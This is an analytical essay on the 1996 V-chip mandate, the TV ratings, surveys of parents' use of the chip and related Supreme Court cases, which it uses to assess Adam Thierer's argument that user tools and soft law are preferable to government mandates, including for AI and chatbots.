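# The V-chip, TV ratings and Adam Thierer's case for user tools over mandates in AI

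## What the V-chip law required and what parents did with it

The V-chip is circuitry in a television set that reads a programme's rating from the signal and blocks programmes above the level a parent has chosen. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress ordered manufacturers to build it into new American sets. It works with the industry's TV Parental Guidelines, usually called the TV ratings. These consist of age categories, such as TV-PG and TV-14, and content letters for violence, sex, language and suggestive dialogue.

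Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has written on media regulation and child safety since the 1990s, argues that ratings, filters and education are a better answer to troubling content than government control. He opposes most new AI mandates (legal duties on companies) on related grounds. The V-chip, a television device, is relevant because legislators worried about children and chatbots face a choice that Congress faced in 1996. They can rely on user tools, which let each household decide what to see or block, or they can require companies to set protective defaults, check ages or withhold content. The V-chip also provides evidence about user tools, because the law put it into homes and researchers then counted who used it.

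### Section 551

Section 551 of the Act, titled "Parental Choice in Television Programming", contains the V-chip provisions. The statutory text, reproduced in the FCC's *Excerpts from V-Chip Legislation*, opens with findings about harm. Congress estimated that the average child watched 25 hours of television a week and would see 8,000 murders on television by the end of elementary school. In the closing findings, Congress declared a "compelling governmental interest" in empowering parents and described blocking technology as "nonintrusive and narrowly tailored". The drafters evidently had a court challenge in mind, since this language comes from strict scrutiny, the hardest test a US speech law can face, which requires a law to serve a compelling aim by the least restrictive means.

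Section 551 required every television with a screen of 13 inches or more, measured diagonally, to let viewers block all programmes sharing a common rating. Congress left the start date to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting. The FCC first proposed July 1998 for half of each manufacturer's models, but manufacturers replied that a television takes 18 to 24 months to design. *Technical Requirements to Enable Blocking of Video Programming based on Program Ratings* (FCC, 1998) set the deadlines at July 1, 1999 for half the models and January 1, 2000 for the rest. The FCC also applied the rule to computers sold with a television tuner and a large enough monitor, and rejected Philips's request to exempt sets in hotels, hospitals and bars.

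The section gave the industry a year to write "voluntary rules" for rating programmes, which the FCC had to find acceptable, and to agree to broadcast the ratings. If the industry failed, the FCC could appoint an advisory committee of parents, broadcasters, producers and others, and prescribe rating guidelines on the committee's recommendations. It could also require distributors to transmit the rating of any programme that already had one, but it could not require anyone to rate a programme. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 551 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1998) described the guidelines it would have written as ones for the industry to follow "on a voluntary basis". The statute also gave the FCC no authority to have programmes rated for their political or religious content.

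So the binding part of the law required manufacturers to offer a tool. Broadcasters did not have to withhold anything, and parents could ignore the chip.

The TV ratings were not entirely voluntary. Television executives at first opposed the scheme, then met President Clinton on February 29, 1996 and agreed to develop ratings "because of political pressure to do so", according to *V-Chip and TV Ratings*, a briefing for Congress (Smith, 1998). Jack Valenti, the film-industry lobbyist who had created the movie ratings, led the group that wrote the TV ratings.

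### The 1997 dispute over content letters

Valenti's group published six age categories in December 1996, from TV-Y for all children to TV-M (later TV-MA) for mature audiences. Critics in Congress and the National Parent-Teacher Association objected that the categories didn't explain why a show received its rating. A parent who minded violence much more than swearing couldn't tell from "TV-PG" whether a show contained either. Many critics wanted letters for sex, violence and language, and some doubted that an industry could credibly rate its own shows. Valenti answered that nobody else could practically rate about 2,000 hours of programming a day.

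Three bills then gave the critics leverage. Two, from Senator Hollings and Representative Markey, would have kept violent programmes off the air at hours when many children watch, unless a V-chip could block them specifically for violence. The third, from Senator Coats, would have made content-based ratings a condition of a station's licence. On July 10, 1997, most of the industry gave in and added the letters: S for sex, V for violence, L for language, D for suggestive dialogue and FV for fantasy violence in children's shows. It also added five outside members to the board that monitors the ratings. In return, Smith reports, many of the leading critics in Congress, though not Hollings, promised to leave ratings, content and scheduling alone for several years.

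Nine advocacy groups, including the American Medical Association, endorsed the revised system. NBC rejected the content letters as a step towards government censorship and kept only the age categories, while the cable network BET used no ratings. The FCC still accepted the system in March 1998, reasoning that Congress had wanted participation wide enough to be useful and could not have meant to let one small station block the whole system. The result was soft law, or governance without binding legal force, but the industry had negotiated it while bills were pending.

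### How a block works

The network or producer rates each episode separately, though a local station may substitute its own rating. The letters change meaning with the age category, so V means "moderate violence" beside TV-PG, "intense violence" beside TV-14 and "graphic violence" beside TV-MA. Unedited films on premium cable channels keep their cinema ratings, which the chip can also read. News, sport and advertisements carry no rating. The FCC thought it acceptable to leave advertisements unrated because blocking a programme would normally block the advertisements inside it, though it conceded that locally inserted ones might get through.

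The broadcaster or network then encodes the rating in the signal. Analogue television carried it on line 21 of the vertical blanking interval, outside the visible picture, where closed captions were already sent. Digital television sends it as data with the programme. NextTV's *V-Chip Encoding Deemed Successful* reported that all of the top 40 basic-cable networks except BET and two shopping channels encoded their programmes or planned to.

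A parent enters a password with the remote control and picks an age category, a content letter or a combination. Choosing TV-PG lets the set block TV-14 and TV-MA automatically. When a programme has a blocked rating, the set mutes the sound, blacks out the picture and removes the captions. By default, the set shows unrated programmes. The FCC chose this default so that the chip would not disrupt the set's normal operation, but manufacturers may offer an option to block unrated programmes.

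In the same order, the FCC also warned that a parent who selected only the letter V, with no age category, would not block a violent programme from a network that did not use letters, which in 1998 meant NBC. It urged manufacturers to put a warning on the screen but did not require one.

The V-chip does not work on streamed video. The FCC explained in 1998 that its rule did not cover computers receiving video over the internet, because V-chip technology could not read the formats used there and the video would carry no encoded rating. Streaming platforms have since adopted the TV ratings voluntarily, but the chip still reads ratings from a television signal. A later inquiry, summarised in the FCC's *Child Safe Viewing Act*, concluded that no single parental control worked across all media platforms. In December 2025 the agency voted to delete 36 rules on obsolete equipment (FCC, 2025), which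 removed the analogue V-chip provisions. The digital requirements remain in the eCFR's *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers*.

### Who used it

Few parents used the V-chip, but that statement doesn't distinguish between owning a set with the chip, knowing the chip is there, trying it, and still using it some months later. The surveys mostly measure one or two of these at a time.

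The Kaiser Family Foundation, a nonprofit that studies health policy, ran the main series of surveys. Its July 2001 survey covered 800 parents of children aged 2 to 17. According to the foundation's *New V-Chip and TV Ratings Study Release* (2001), 40% of parents owned a television with a V-chip, and 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, used it to block sexual or violent programmes. Far more parents, 56%, relied on the ratings shown on screen, as The Christian Science Monitor's *TV, kids, V-chips* reported from the same survey. The share was similar in 1998, before manufacturers had to install any chips. The foundation's *Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System* found that 54% of parents used the ratings then and 45% said they had stopped a child from watching something because of one. Many parents seem to have wanted the information and done the blocking themselves.

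Kaiser's 2004 telephone survey of 1,001 parents gives the best view of where the rest went, because it sorted the whole sample:

- 26% had not bought a television since January 2000, when the requirement took full effect.
- 39% had bought one but did not think it contained a V-chip.
- 20% knew they had a V-chip and had never used it.
- 15% had used it.

If the new sets were large enough to require a chip, more than half of the parents who owned one did not know it. Of the 35% of parents who did know, just over two in five had tried it. About twice as many parents had never used the chip because they did not know they had it as because they chose not to. The 15% figure counts parents who had ever used the chip, so it doesn't show how many kept it on.

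Between 1999 and 2001, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center followed 150 families with children aged 7 to 10. They gave 110 of the families a new television with a V-chip, some with detailed instructions and some without, and kept the rest as a control group. Over the year, 77 of the 110 families (70%) never used the chip, 24 tried it but stopped, and nine (8%) used it regularly. Since all 110 had the device and some had detailed instructions, the result counts against the idea that publicity alone would have led parents to use it. The sample was small and covered a narrow age range, though parents of children that age ought to be among the likelier users.

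The V-chip's menus were clearly part of the problem. The FCC's 2007 report on television violence cited research that described programming the chip as a "multi-step and often confusing process" and found that only 27% of parents in the study group figured out how to do it.

A Zogby poll in March 2007 found that 88% of respondents had used neither the V-chip nor cable-box controls in the previous week. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, called the industry's education effort a failure, while TV Watch, a group that promotes parental controls, called the survey's method biased. Asking about the previous week was certainly a poor way to measure use of a device that a parent can set once and forget. The poll also did not separate parents who had never heard of the chip from those who had decided against it.

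For *Parents, Children & Media*, the Kaiser Family Foundation surveyed 1,008 parents that year and held six focus groups. Parents said they were gaining control over their children's exposure to sex and violence. Two in three said they already closely tracked what their children watched and played, Fox News reported, yet there was also broad support for new federal limits on television content. Parents were describing their own diligence, probably in flattering terms, but their answers make it hard to assume that every child in a home with an unused V-chip was unsupervised.

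### Whether the ratings were right

The V-chip blocks programmes according to their ratings, and there is little evidence on whether those ratings are accurate. In Kaiser's 2001 survey, 40% of parents thought the networks' ratings were inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parents Divided on Kids and TV* (2001). But many of the parents surveyed did not understand the ratings. The Kaiser Family Foundation (2001) found that 62% knew what V meant and only 5% knew what D meant. The industry's monitoring board had given a much more favourable picture in February 1998, when it reported that only three of the 162 comments received since the letters were introduced were negative. Neither the survey nor the count of comments involved checking the labels against a sample of programmes.

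In 2019, Congress told the FCC to report on the accuracy of the ratings and the board's oversight of them. The FCC (2026) repeats the suggestions its Media Bureau made in that report: random audits or spot checks in addition to the board's existing surveys, public figures on complaints and their outcomes, and at least one public meeting a year. The bureau was still suggesting spot checks more than twenty years after the ratings began, so there was probably little public data on their accuracy.

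On April 22, 2026, the Media Bureau reopened the subject and asked whether the board had acted on those suggestions and whether a programme gets the same rating on broadcast, cable and streaming. Its notice mentions complaints of "ratings creep", in which mature material drifts into categories for young children, but gives no measurements. The Bureau also asked whether shows rated TV-Y, TV-Y7 or TV-G should carry a different rating or a description if they include gender identity themes, and this question came to dominate the debate. Markey, who wrote the V-chip law and is now a senator, condemned the inquiry as an attempt to use that law to pressure the ratings system, according to Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026). Sixty-eight House members argued that the FCC has no authority to prescribe rating guidelines, Winslow (2026) reported in *House Dems `Strongly Oppose' FCC Attempts to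 `Censor' Transgender Content*.

The House members have a fair argument from the text of Section 551. The FCC could write guidelines only if the industry missed its deadline, and the FCC found in 1998 that the industry had met the statute's terms. But the notice only asks for comments. The dispute was still going on September 25, when FCC chairman Brendan Carr said he was "deeply concerned" by the Democrats' position (Jacobson, 2026, *Carr Slams D.C. Democrats Over TV Gender Identity Concerns*).

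### One programme in one home

Suppose a cable network shows a police drama with a bloody stabbing at eight in the evening, and the parents of an eight-year-old would want it blocked. All of the following have to hold:

1. The scene is in a rated programme. In a news report or a locally inserted advertisement, the chip would let it through.
2. The network rates the episode correctly, say TV-14-V. If it settles for TV-PG, a household that blocks from TV-14 upwards will see the stabbing.
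3. The rating is in the signal and reaches the set intact.
4. The child is watching broadcast or cable television on a set with the chip. **Families drop out here:** a quarter of Kaiser's 2004 sample had bought no set since the requirement took full effect. Streaming takes the programme out of the chip's reach whatever the age of the set.
5. The parents know the chip exists. **This is the largest loss in the 2004 survey.**
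6. They want to use it. **Families drop out here too,** since a fifth of the 2004 sample knew about the chip and had never used it, though some of them may have got stuck at one of the next two steps.
7. They understand the ratings well enough to choose a level. **Many parents did not,** at least where the content letters were concerned.
8. They get through the set-up menus. **The research that the FCC cited in 2007 shows most parents failing at this.**
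9. They leave the block on, including after it interrupts something an adult wanted to watch. **Most of the Annenberg families who tried the chip did not keep using it.**
10. The child does not get past the password or go and watch on another screen. Critics raised both the password and small sets without a chip before the first V-chip televisions went on sale.

These figures come from different samples in different years, so multiplying them would not give a success rate for the chip. Some families who drop out also keep their children from seeing the stabbing in other ways. A household that turns the television off at seven gets the same protection without any of the ten steps, but the surveys count it as a non-user, which Thierer emphasizes.

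## Thierer's case for user tools on television and the internet

Thierer set out his case for user tools in the book *Parental Controls & Online Child Protection*, which includes a section on household rules. The Progress & Freedom Foundation, a free-market think tank where he then worked, published the first edition in June 2007. He announced it on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology-policy blog, and revised it every year. Version 4.0 (2009) has more than 250 pages and 725 references.

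Most of the book is a catalogue of user tools. It covers the V-chip and TV ratings, cable and satellite boxes, DVD players, phones, game consoles, internet filters, software that monitors instant messages, search-engine settings and devices that cap a child's screen time. Thierer also includes tools that help families find what they want, such as a video recorder on which parents can build a library of approved programmes. He sorts household rules into four kinds: what a child may watch, where, when and for how long, and under what conditions, such as finishing homework first. He puts education above the technology, and he argues against age verification and mandatory labels for websites.

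### The argument

Thierer's argument starts from the fact that households differ. In *Why Regulate Broadcasting?*, a 2007 law review article, he points to the Atlanta television market, where nearly 58% of voters had chosen George W. Bush and the top-rated show was "Desperate Housewives", which the Parents Television Council regularly listed among the worst on television. Thierer asks how the FCC could find a "community standard" for a country in which conservative areas watch what conservative campaigners want off the air. The example doesn't prove that conservatives were watching, since the other 42% of voters may have supplied much of the audience, but few people would dispute that families differ.

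User tools let each family apply its own standard. Thierer accepts that this was once hard. When parents' only control was to turn the television off, the FCC could plausibly claim to be acting on their behalf. He argues that the FCC lost this justification once parents could block a programme themselves.

He then argues that tools are plentiful and getting better, citing many besides the V-chip. TVGuardian, which he credits with more than seven million users, checks a programme's closed captions against a list of more than 150 offensive words and phrases and mutes the sound when it finds one. The Weemote, a $24.95 remote control for children, has a few large buttons that parents assign to approved channels. These examples are good evidence that companies sell such tools, but much weaker evidence that the tools protect many children.

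Thierer concludes that user tools are a less restrictive alternative to government control, meaning they pursue the same aim while burdening less lawful speech. A fine that drives a programme off the air removes it from every home, including the two thirds of American homes with no children, while a block removes it only from the home that sets it. He therefore argues that household controls "need not be perfect to be preferable to government controls".

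### Blocking, filters and ratings in the Supreme Court

The phrase "less restrictive alternative" comes from strict scrutiny, the test courts apply when a government restricts lawful speech because of its content. The government must prove that a less restrictive measure would not achieve its aim. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), which struck down an internet indecency law, the Supreme Court asked whether the alternatives "would be at least as effective". The Court later applied the test to cable television, the web and video games.

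*United States v. Playboy* (2000) concerned Section 505 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the same law that required the V-chip. Cable companies scrambled sex channels for households that had not paid for them, but pictures or sound sometimes bled through. Section 505 required the companies to scramble those channels completely or show them only at hours when children were unlikely to be watching. Most companies chose the second option, so adults lost the channels for most of the day. The Supreme Court struck down Section 505 by five votes to four, pointing to Section 504 of the same Act, which required cable companies to block any channel free of charge for any household that asked.

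In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the law at issue was the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. It threatened commercial websites with fines and prison for posting material "harmful to minors" where minors could reach it, though a site could defend itself by showing that it checked ages. This time the Court pointed to filtering software. A filter restricts what one household receives, and it also works on foreign sites, which one witness thought supplied 40% of such material. The justices voted five to four to keep the law on hold until a trial. The lower courts then struck it down, and the government's last appeal failed in January 2009. (In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court applied a more lenient test to a Texas age-check law.)

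Justice Breyer, dissenting in *Ashcroft*, argued that filters could not count as an alternative to the law because they were already on the market when Congress passed it, and leaving things as they are always restricts less speech than legislating. The majority replied that Congress could do more to promote filters. Robert Peters of Morality in Media, a campaign group, faulted the judges for continuing to believe that parents' use of filters would protect children. Thierer's book is open to Breyer's objection, since it is mostly a list of things parents could already buy.

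In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down, by seven votes to two, a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. Thierer recalled on the Technology Liberation Front that he and his colleague Berin Szoka had joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation in filing a brief against the law. The Court thought the game industry's voluntary ratings, which shops enforced, left only a modest gap for the state to fill. The ratings supported the decision, but its main grounds were that violent games are protected speech and that California had not proved they harm children.

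The test applies only when the government restricts speech, but Thierer would like to extend its reasoning to other regulation. He asked why the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had relied on filters to fight internet indecency laws, would not accept user tools in place of privacy regulation. The ACLU replied that constitutional doctrine treats regulation of speech differently from regulation of online tracking. Thierer and Szoka answer that collecting information is itself part of speech. Where courts reject that argument, he has to show that user tools work better than a rule, because showing that they are less restrictive is not enough.

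### Using the V-chip against the indecency rules

Broadcasting had never received this much protection. In *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court let the FCC penalise a radio station for an afternoon broadcast of a comedian's monologue about swear words. The Court reasoned that broadcasting was "uniquely pervasive" and reached children in their homes. In 2004 the FCC began to treat even a single "fleeting" expletive as indecent, and Fox challenged the policy.

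The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, and Thierer's foundation filed a brief on Fox's side in August 2008, which Thierer summarised in *CDT PFF Supreme Court Brief in FCC v. Fox Case* (2008). The two groups argued that parents could now block broadcasts with the V-chip or a set-top box, and could use a recorder to choose what their children watched and when. The same programmes also reached people over cable, satellite and the internet. In the groups' view, families were therefore no longer helpless against intrusive broadcasts, and the FCC had lost its reason for giving broadcasting less protection than other media.

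The brief also challenged the complaint figures that the FCC cited as evidence of public anger. Thierer had found that the FCC began counting identical form letters separately in 2003 and counting copies sent to several of its offices in 2004. One group, the Parents Television Council, had sent 99.8% of the complaints in 2003.

The Department of Justice, defending the FCC, relied on *Pacifica*'s description of the home as a place where people should not have to face uninvited and offensive sights and sounds. The V-chip was also poorly suited to blocking the expletives in the case, which came from celebrities at live awards shows, because the chip can act only on the rating that a network has already assigned.

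The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure in 2009 and left the free-speech question open. When the case returned to the appeals court in 2010, the judges wrote that parents could now block indecent programmes "in a way that was not possible in 1978", a passage that Thierer quoted on the Technology Liberation Front. They still considered themselves bound by *Pacifica* and struck down the policy for vagueness. In 2012 the Supreme Court threw out that judgment too. Elwood, Marwell and White note that free speech had taken up most of the oral argument, but the Court ruled for the broadcasters on a narrow due-process ground and never decided whether the V-chip had made *Pacifica* obsolete.

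### What an unused V-chip shows

Thierer does not dispute that few parents used the V-chip. In a comment quoted by NetFamilyNews (2007), he called parents' neglect of the controls they say they want "one of the great mysteries of the parental controls debate". He offered his explanation in *The Perils of Mandatory Parental Controls and Restrictive Defaults* (2008). Almost 68% of American homes have no children under 18. Many homes with children rely on house rules. Parents of toddlers keep them away from most media, and parents of older teenagers often prefer to trust them or talk to them. Households that don't use the tools may therefore be making a sensible choice.

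Some parents who ignored the V-chip used other tools to control what their children watched. Thierer cites a 2005 survey by Russell Research in which twice as many parents frequently used cable or satellite controls as used the V-chip. A parent writing in Princeton CITP's *Voluntary Filtering Works for Us* describes letting the children watch anything with a children's rating and making them ask about the rest. The family enforced this rule with its TiVo recorder and never used the V-chip in its television, so a survey of V-chip use would have missed their filtering.

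The point about childless homes is a good argument against imposing a block on everyone, but it can't explain the low figures in the Kaiser surveys, because Kaiser interviewed only parents. House rules may explain why many parents who knew about the chip had never used it. They can't explain non-use among the larger group of parents who didn't think their new set contained a chip, since those parents weren't deciding whether to use it.

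Thierer gave little weight to the possibility that parents didn't know about the tools or found them confusing. He thought it "increasingly unlikely" by 2008 that parents were unaware of them, but his evidence was that more parents recognised the ratings, and a parent can know what TV-14 means without knowing that the television can block it. He also wrote that most controls were one or two clicks away and no harder to set up than a video recorder. Research on V-chip menus that the FCC had cited a year earlier suggested otherwise. Amy Jordan, who led the Annenberg study of families with new sets, recalled in *APPC Research Cited in FCC Report* that the chip was "neither well-understood nor frequently used".

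*Playboy* supports Thierer's case more than the surveys do, because it shows that a court can strike down a speech restriction when a user tool is available, even if hardly anyone uses it. Fewer than 0.5% of cable subscribers had asked for a free block under Section 504, and the government said this proved that voluntary blocking did not work. The Court answered that parents might not know they could ask, cable companies might handle requests badly, or parents might not think the problem serious. The government had to prove which explanation was right, and it hadn't. The Court added that judges "should not presume parents, given full information, will fail to act".

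But many V-chip owners did not have full information. The remedy in *Playboy*, as in Thierer's work, is better publicity. He proposed clearer manuals, tip sheets, helplines and government campaigns like the ones for seat belts. The Annenberg result counts against relying on publicity alone, though it doesn't show whether parents didn't want to use the chip, as Thierer would expect, or gave up on its menus. In either case, the presumption in *Playboy* sets the burden of proof in court, but a legislature deciding whether to require a better tool is free to consider what parents actually did.

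When some parents plainly fail to supervise their children, Thierer's case rests on a principle rather than on whether tools work. He wrote in 2007 that the state should not use "poor parental judgment as an excuse to intervene". People who think children are entitled to protection even when their parents neglect to provide it will not accept this principle, and no survey of V-chip use could settle that disagreement.

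Thierer came to expect less from blocking. In *6 Ways Conservatives Betray Their First Principles with Online Child Safety Regulations* (2022), he describes parental controls as "helpful speed bumps" and prefers those that prompt a conversation between parent and child. He favors combining them with education and enforcement of existing laws.

### Mandatory controls and restrictive defaults

In his 2008 paper, Thierer argued against a proposal that went further than the V-chip law. It would require companies to build controls into every television, console and computer and ship them at the strictest setting, so a new television would block everything above TV-Y until an adult changed the setting. Thierer thought requiring the controls was "largely unnecessary" because nearly all of these devices already had them. He added that governments are bad at picking technology and may lock in an inferior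 product or enrich a well-connected vendor.

His main objection was to the default, the setting that applies when the user changes nothing. He predicted that:

- Adults would think their new television was broken and flood the helplines.
- If companies sold locked and unlocked versions, many parents would buy the unlocked one to avoid the bother.
- Children would crack the locked version, as he says happened within days when Australia released subsidised filters.
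- Foreign sellers would ship unlocked devices, and regulators would end up having to check buyers' ages.
- Some parents would trust the lock and stop paying attention.
- Companies stuck with an unpopular feature would weaken their controls or give up rating programmes, which they did voluntarily.

He also expected the law to fail in court. He counted roughly a dozen rulings that had stopped governments from giving legal force to private ratings, mostly film ratings.

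Thierer gives little evidence for these predictions, and several of them depend on the strictest possible setting. A default that blocked only TV-MA would annoy far fewer adults and give parents less reason to look for an unlocked set. The V-chip's record suggests that defaults matter a great deal, since most parents who had the chip never changed its setting. Supporters of protective defaults can say that this inertia would benefit children, while Thierer sees it as a reason to keep government from choosing the default.

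Thierer accepts protective defaults when companies choose them. He praised children's services that start with strict settings, and industry codes that include default controls. But in *Neelie Kroes & Privacy By Design vs. Privacy by Default* (2011), he criticised a European commissioner who wanted minors' social-network profiles to be visible only to approved contacts unless the minors changed the setting. He argued that companies should set the defaults and users should be free to change them. He and Szoka had earlier rejected the idea that officials could "nudge" people towards better choices about speech, arguing that officials can't know what other people want when preferences are so subjective.

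### The Child Safe Viewing Act

Thierer's case against mandates also applied to a real bill, Senator Mark Pryor's Child Safe Viewing Act, introduced in February 2007. The bill would at first have let the FCC "encourage or require" the use of advanced blocking technology, but a Senate committee deleted those words. The version President Bush signed, the *Child Safe Viewing Act of 2007* (2008), ordered only a study of tools that help parents block content they find objectionable.

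Thierer welcomed the deletion on the Technology Liberation Front but still disliked two of the subjects the FCC had to study. One was blocking technology for wireless and internet platforms, where the agency had no authority over content. The other was technology that would "operate independently of ratings pre-assigned by the creator". He feared this would lead to universal ratings, a single scale for all media the government would impose or endorse. Five FCC commissioners would then replace the ratings boards' values with their own, and he saw no reason to think they would rate programmes any better. He admitted he might be "overplaying these fears".

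Some of the products Thierer had recommended in 2007 already worked without a rating from a program's creator. TVGuardian reads captions, and TiVo's KidZone used recommendations from outside groups, including the Parents Television Council. A government could study tools like these without wanting to rate anything itself.

Thierer sent the FCC more than 150 pages of comments in April 2009, arguing that most homes did not need parental controls and that the search for one universal tool was "quixotic". The FCC's report, published on August 31, contained some support for each side. According to TV Technology's *FCC Seeks Multiplatform Content Blockers*, it described many products, as Thierer's book had, but none that worked across all media, and controls varied greatly even within one medium. RBR's *FCC releases Child Safe Viewing report* adds that parents' awareness was still spotty. Thierer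 had called ignorance of the tools increasingly unlikely more than a year earlier. The FCC ordered no new controls or ratings but opened a second inquiry.

### An alternative that regulation created

The V-chip is an odd example to use in an argument against mandates, because a mandate put it in televisions. Thierer barely discusses this. In *Why Regulate Broadcasting?* he calls the chip "a standard feature" of sets built after January 2000 and mentions the statute only in a footnote. In the 2008 paper he cites the chip's presence in every television as a reason not to require controls, and a few lines later he warns against letting governments choose a technology. That warning would have applied in 1996 to Section 551, the V-chip mandate, but he does not say whether Congress was wrong to pass it.

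The libertarian Cato Institute argued that there was "nothing voluntary" about ratings that an industry wrote under a government deadline. In another article on the V-chip, it predicted that officials would use informal pressure to influence the ratings once the chip was in place. The FCC's 2026 questions about gender identity themes resemble the pressure Cato predicted.

The inconsistency does not undermine Thierer's legal argument, because a court looking for a less restrictive alternative asks whether a tool is available and would work, regardless of who put it there. In *Playboy*, the alternative was itself a mandate, since Section 504 required cable companies to block channels on request.

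The evidence weakens Thierer's policy argument more. Cable companies and TiVo went beyond what Section 551 required, which supports his claim that the market will supply tools. But when their boxes block a programme by its rating, they use the TV ratings, which the industry developed only under pressure from Congress.

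## How Thierer carries the argument to AI

Thierer draws lessons for AI from older media most directly in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (2020), a law review article that mentions neither the V-chip nor the TV ratings. He examines how American officials handled internet domain names, media content, privacy and cybersecurity, and asks what lessons this holds for newer technologies. The section on content covers films, video games, websites and the FCC's pressure on broadcasters. His September 2025 testimony to Congress on AI doesn't mention the V-chip either. Thierer doesn't compare television ratings with AI himself, so any link between them has to be reconstructed from arguments he makes in both fields.

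The omission is surprising, because the video game system he considers a relative success works much like the V-chip. The Entertainment Software Rating Board, which the industry founded in 1994, rates games, and consoles read the ratings and let parents block games above a chosen age. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo agreed to build in these controls, whereas Congress ordered television manufacturers to install the V-chip. That mandate would not have fit in an article on soft law, but the TV ratings would have fit well.

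Thierer also leaves the V-chip out of his account of the 1990s, the period he wants AI policy to imitate. On *A tech policy bonanza! The FCC, FTC, AI regulations, and more*, a March 2025 podcast from the free-speech group FIRE, he said the Telecommunications Act of 1996 was about getting government out of regulating communications and media. He gave most of the credit to Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. But the same Act also mandated the V-chip. Thierer conceded that the decade's hands-off approach had exceptions, but the ones he named were obscenity and encryption.

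### Law that falls behind

Thierer's case on AI combines a claim about speed with a claim about free speech. The first is what he calls the "pacing problem", that law cannot keep up with technology that changes faster and faster. He cites a Deloitte analysis that found agencies had never updated 67% of federal regulations. Congress has few technical staff, and its members are often still studying one product when the next arrives. Meanwhile the public gets used to the new product and expects a better one, so the product becomes very hard to withdraw.

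The V-chip's history partly supports Thierer, because the chip can't read streamed video. But most parents who owned one didn't use it even before streaming was common, so the pacing problem does not explain the low use.

On the podcast, Thierer said that one person's pacing problem is another's "pacing benefit", because the delay in regulating new technology protects it from bad regulation. A parent who thinks a product is harming children would see the same delay as time when children are left unprotected.

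State legislatures have moved faster than this argument suggests. In March 2025 Thierer counted 800 AI bills introduced in about 70 days, most of them in the states. R Street Institute's *AI, free speech, and America's real advantage over China*, an April 2026 essay apparently by Thierer and FIRE's president, Greg Lukianoff, put the total for 2025 at more than 1,200 bills, of which 145 became law. Thierer's complaint had shifted from laws coming too late to laws coming too early and in too many versions. Both complaints can be true, since a law passed in haste may also go out of date quickly. But legislators passed 145 of these bills in a year, so they don't need soft law merely as a substitute for laws they can't pass.

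### AI output as speech

The free-speech claim comes from Thierer's media work, where he relied on court rulings against content rules. He applied it to AI in the R Street Institute's *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, an April 2025 essay with Lukianoff and Dean Ball, an AI policy writer. They opposed state bills on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning bias in automated decisions about things like jobs and insurance. The bills would require developers and the businesses using their systems to write risk plans, and could make them liable for negligence. Thierer, Lukianoff and Ball expected companies to censor their models to avoid lawsuits. They compared the bills to punishing a library because a bigot had borrowed its books, and said the state should punish the bigot instead.

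The 2026 essay goes further by treating AI systems as made of speech, since they are built from words and numbers. It concludes that any attempt to control their output raises free-speech concerns from the start.

The library comparison works best when a user does something wrong with information from an AI. It is harder to apply to a companion chatbot, an AI system offered or used as a friend, partner or confidant. If conversations with one harm a child, the child is the reader, and there may be no third person to punish. The 2025 essay is about discrimination law, not children, so it does not settle what Thierer would say about such a case.

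### Soft law and the threat behind it

Thierer defines hard law as binding rules that a government issues through formal procedures. Soft law covers looser methods, such as agency guidance, workshops, industry codes, certification, education, and negotiations among companies, officials and campaigners. He treats the two as points on a continuum and writes that "soft law frequently develops in the shadow of hard law". He repeats the slogan that government steers and industry rows.

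The TV ratings fit this description closely, because the industry wrote and revised them under pressure from Congress. Thierer gives a similar account of video games, whose makers founded their ratings board while lawmakers were proposing limits on children's access.

This history complicates Thierer's AI policy. He wants Congress to block many state AI laws. If companies write useful codes partly because they fear legislation, removing that fear may weaken the codes. Lawsuits and the prospect of federal rules would keep some pressure on AI companies, but he offers little reason to think that pressure would be enough.

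He also objects to some of the pressure that has produced voluntary restraint in the past. For decades the FCC influenced programmes by hinting at trouble over a station's licence, a practice called "regulation by raised eyebrow". On the podcast Thierer called it backdoor censorship and accused FCC chairman Brendan Carr of reviving it, after Carr demanded answers from Google about complaints that YouTube TV discriminated against religious programming. In the 2020 article he asked where an agency's advice on privacy ends and its threats begin, but didn't answer. It is similarly hard to say whether the TV ratings came from advice or threats.

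### Which schemes worked

The 2020 article also compares rating schemes that lasted with ones that collapsed. In the 1990s, the Internet Content Rating Association and the Platform for Internet Content Selection tried to label websites so that browsers could block pages a household didn't want. Few sites labelled themselves, web pages kept changing, and the categories were hard to define. Film and game ratings did better because they covered a limited number of professional works and a few large distributors enforced them. Thierer calls it an "uncomfortable reality" that voluntary schemes needed this much private market power.

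Chatbots resemble both cases. A ratings board can't label a chatbot's replies in advance, as it can a film, because the chatbot writes them during the conversation. But a handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, and they could agree on common age settings, as the console makers did. Thierer does not take the analysis this far, but his criteria suggest that labelling individual replies would work poorly and that account-level controls might work.

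In the article, Thierer presents user tools as a response to the volume of online material. He cites a calculation that YouTube would make about 26,000 mistakes a month even if it screened videos with 99.99% accuracy. He also notes that five task forces on online safety between 2000 and 2009 recommended education, good industry practice and tools for users.

Thierer makes only modest claims for what soft law can do for children. He expects it to work better on technical problems, such as managing domain names, than on contested values, such as online safety, though he thinks the same is true of hard law. When other methods fail, he falls back on public education, which he considers particularly well suited to fast-moving technologies such as AI, though he expects critics to call it toothless.

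The V-chip gives those critics some support. Most families who received one in the Annenberg study never used it, even though some had detailed instructions. But teaching a child to be wary of a chatbot is different from teaching a parent to use a menu, so the result is only weak evidence about education in general.

### From voluntary codes to federal preemption

In early 2023 Thierer published two studies on AI for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank where he is a senior fellow. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* argued that developers should generally be free to build AI systems without asking permission first, and used the regulation of broadcasting and telephones before the internet as a warning. A month later, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* addressed the risks. Thierer thought eliminating them was unrealistic, so he aimed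 to reduce them, and he preferred "less restrictive" methods such as professional codes and audits to uniform mandates.

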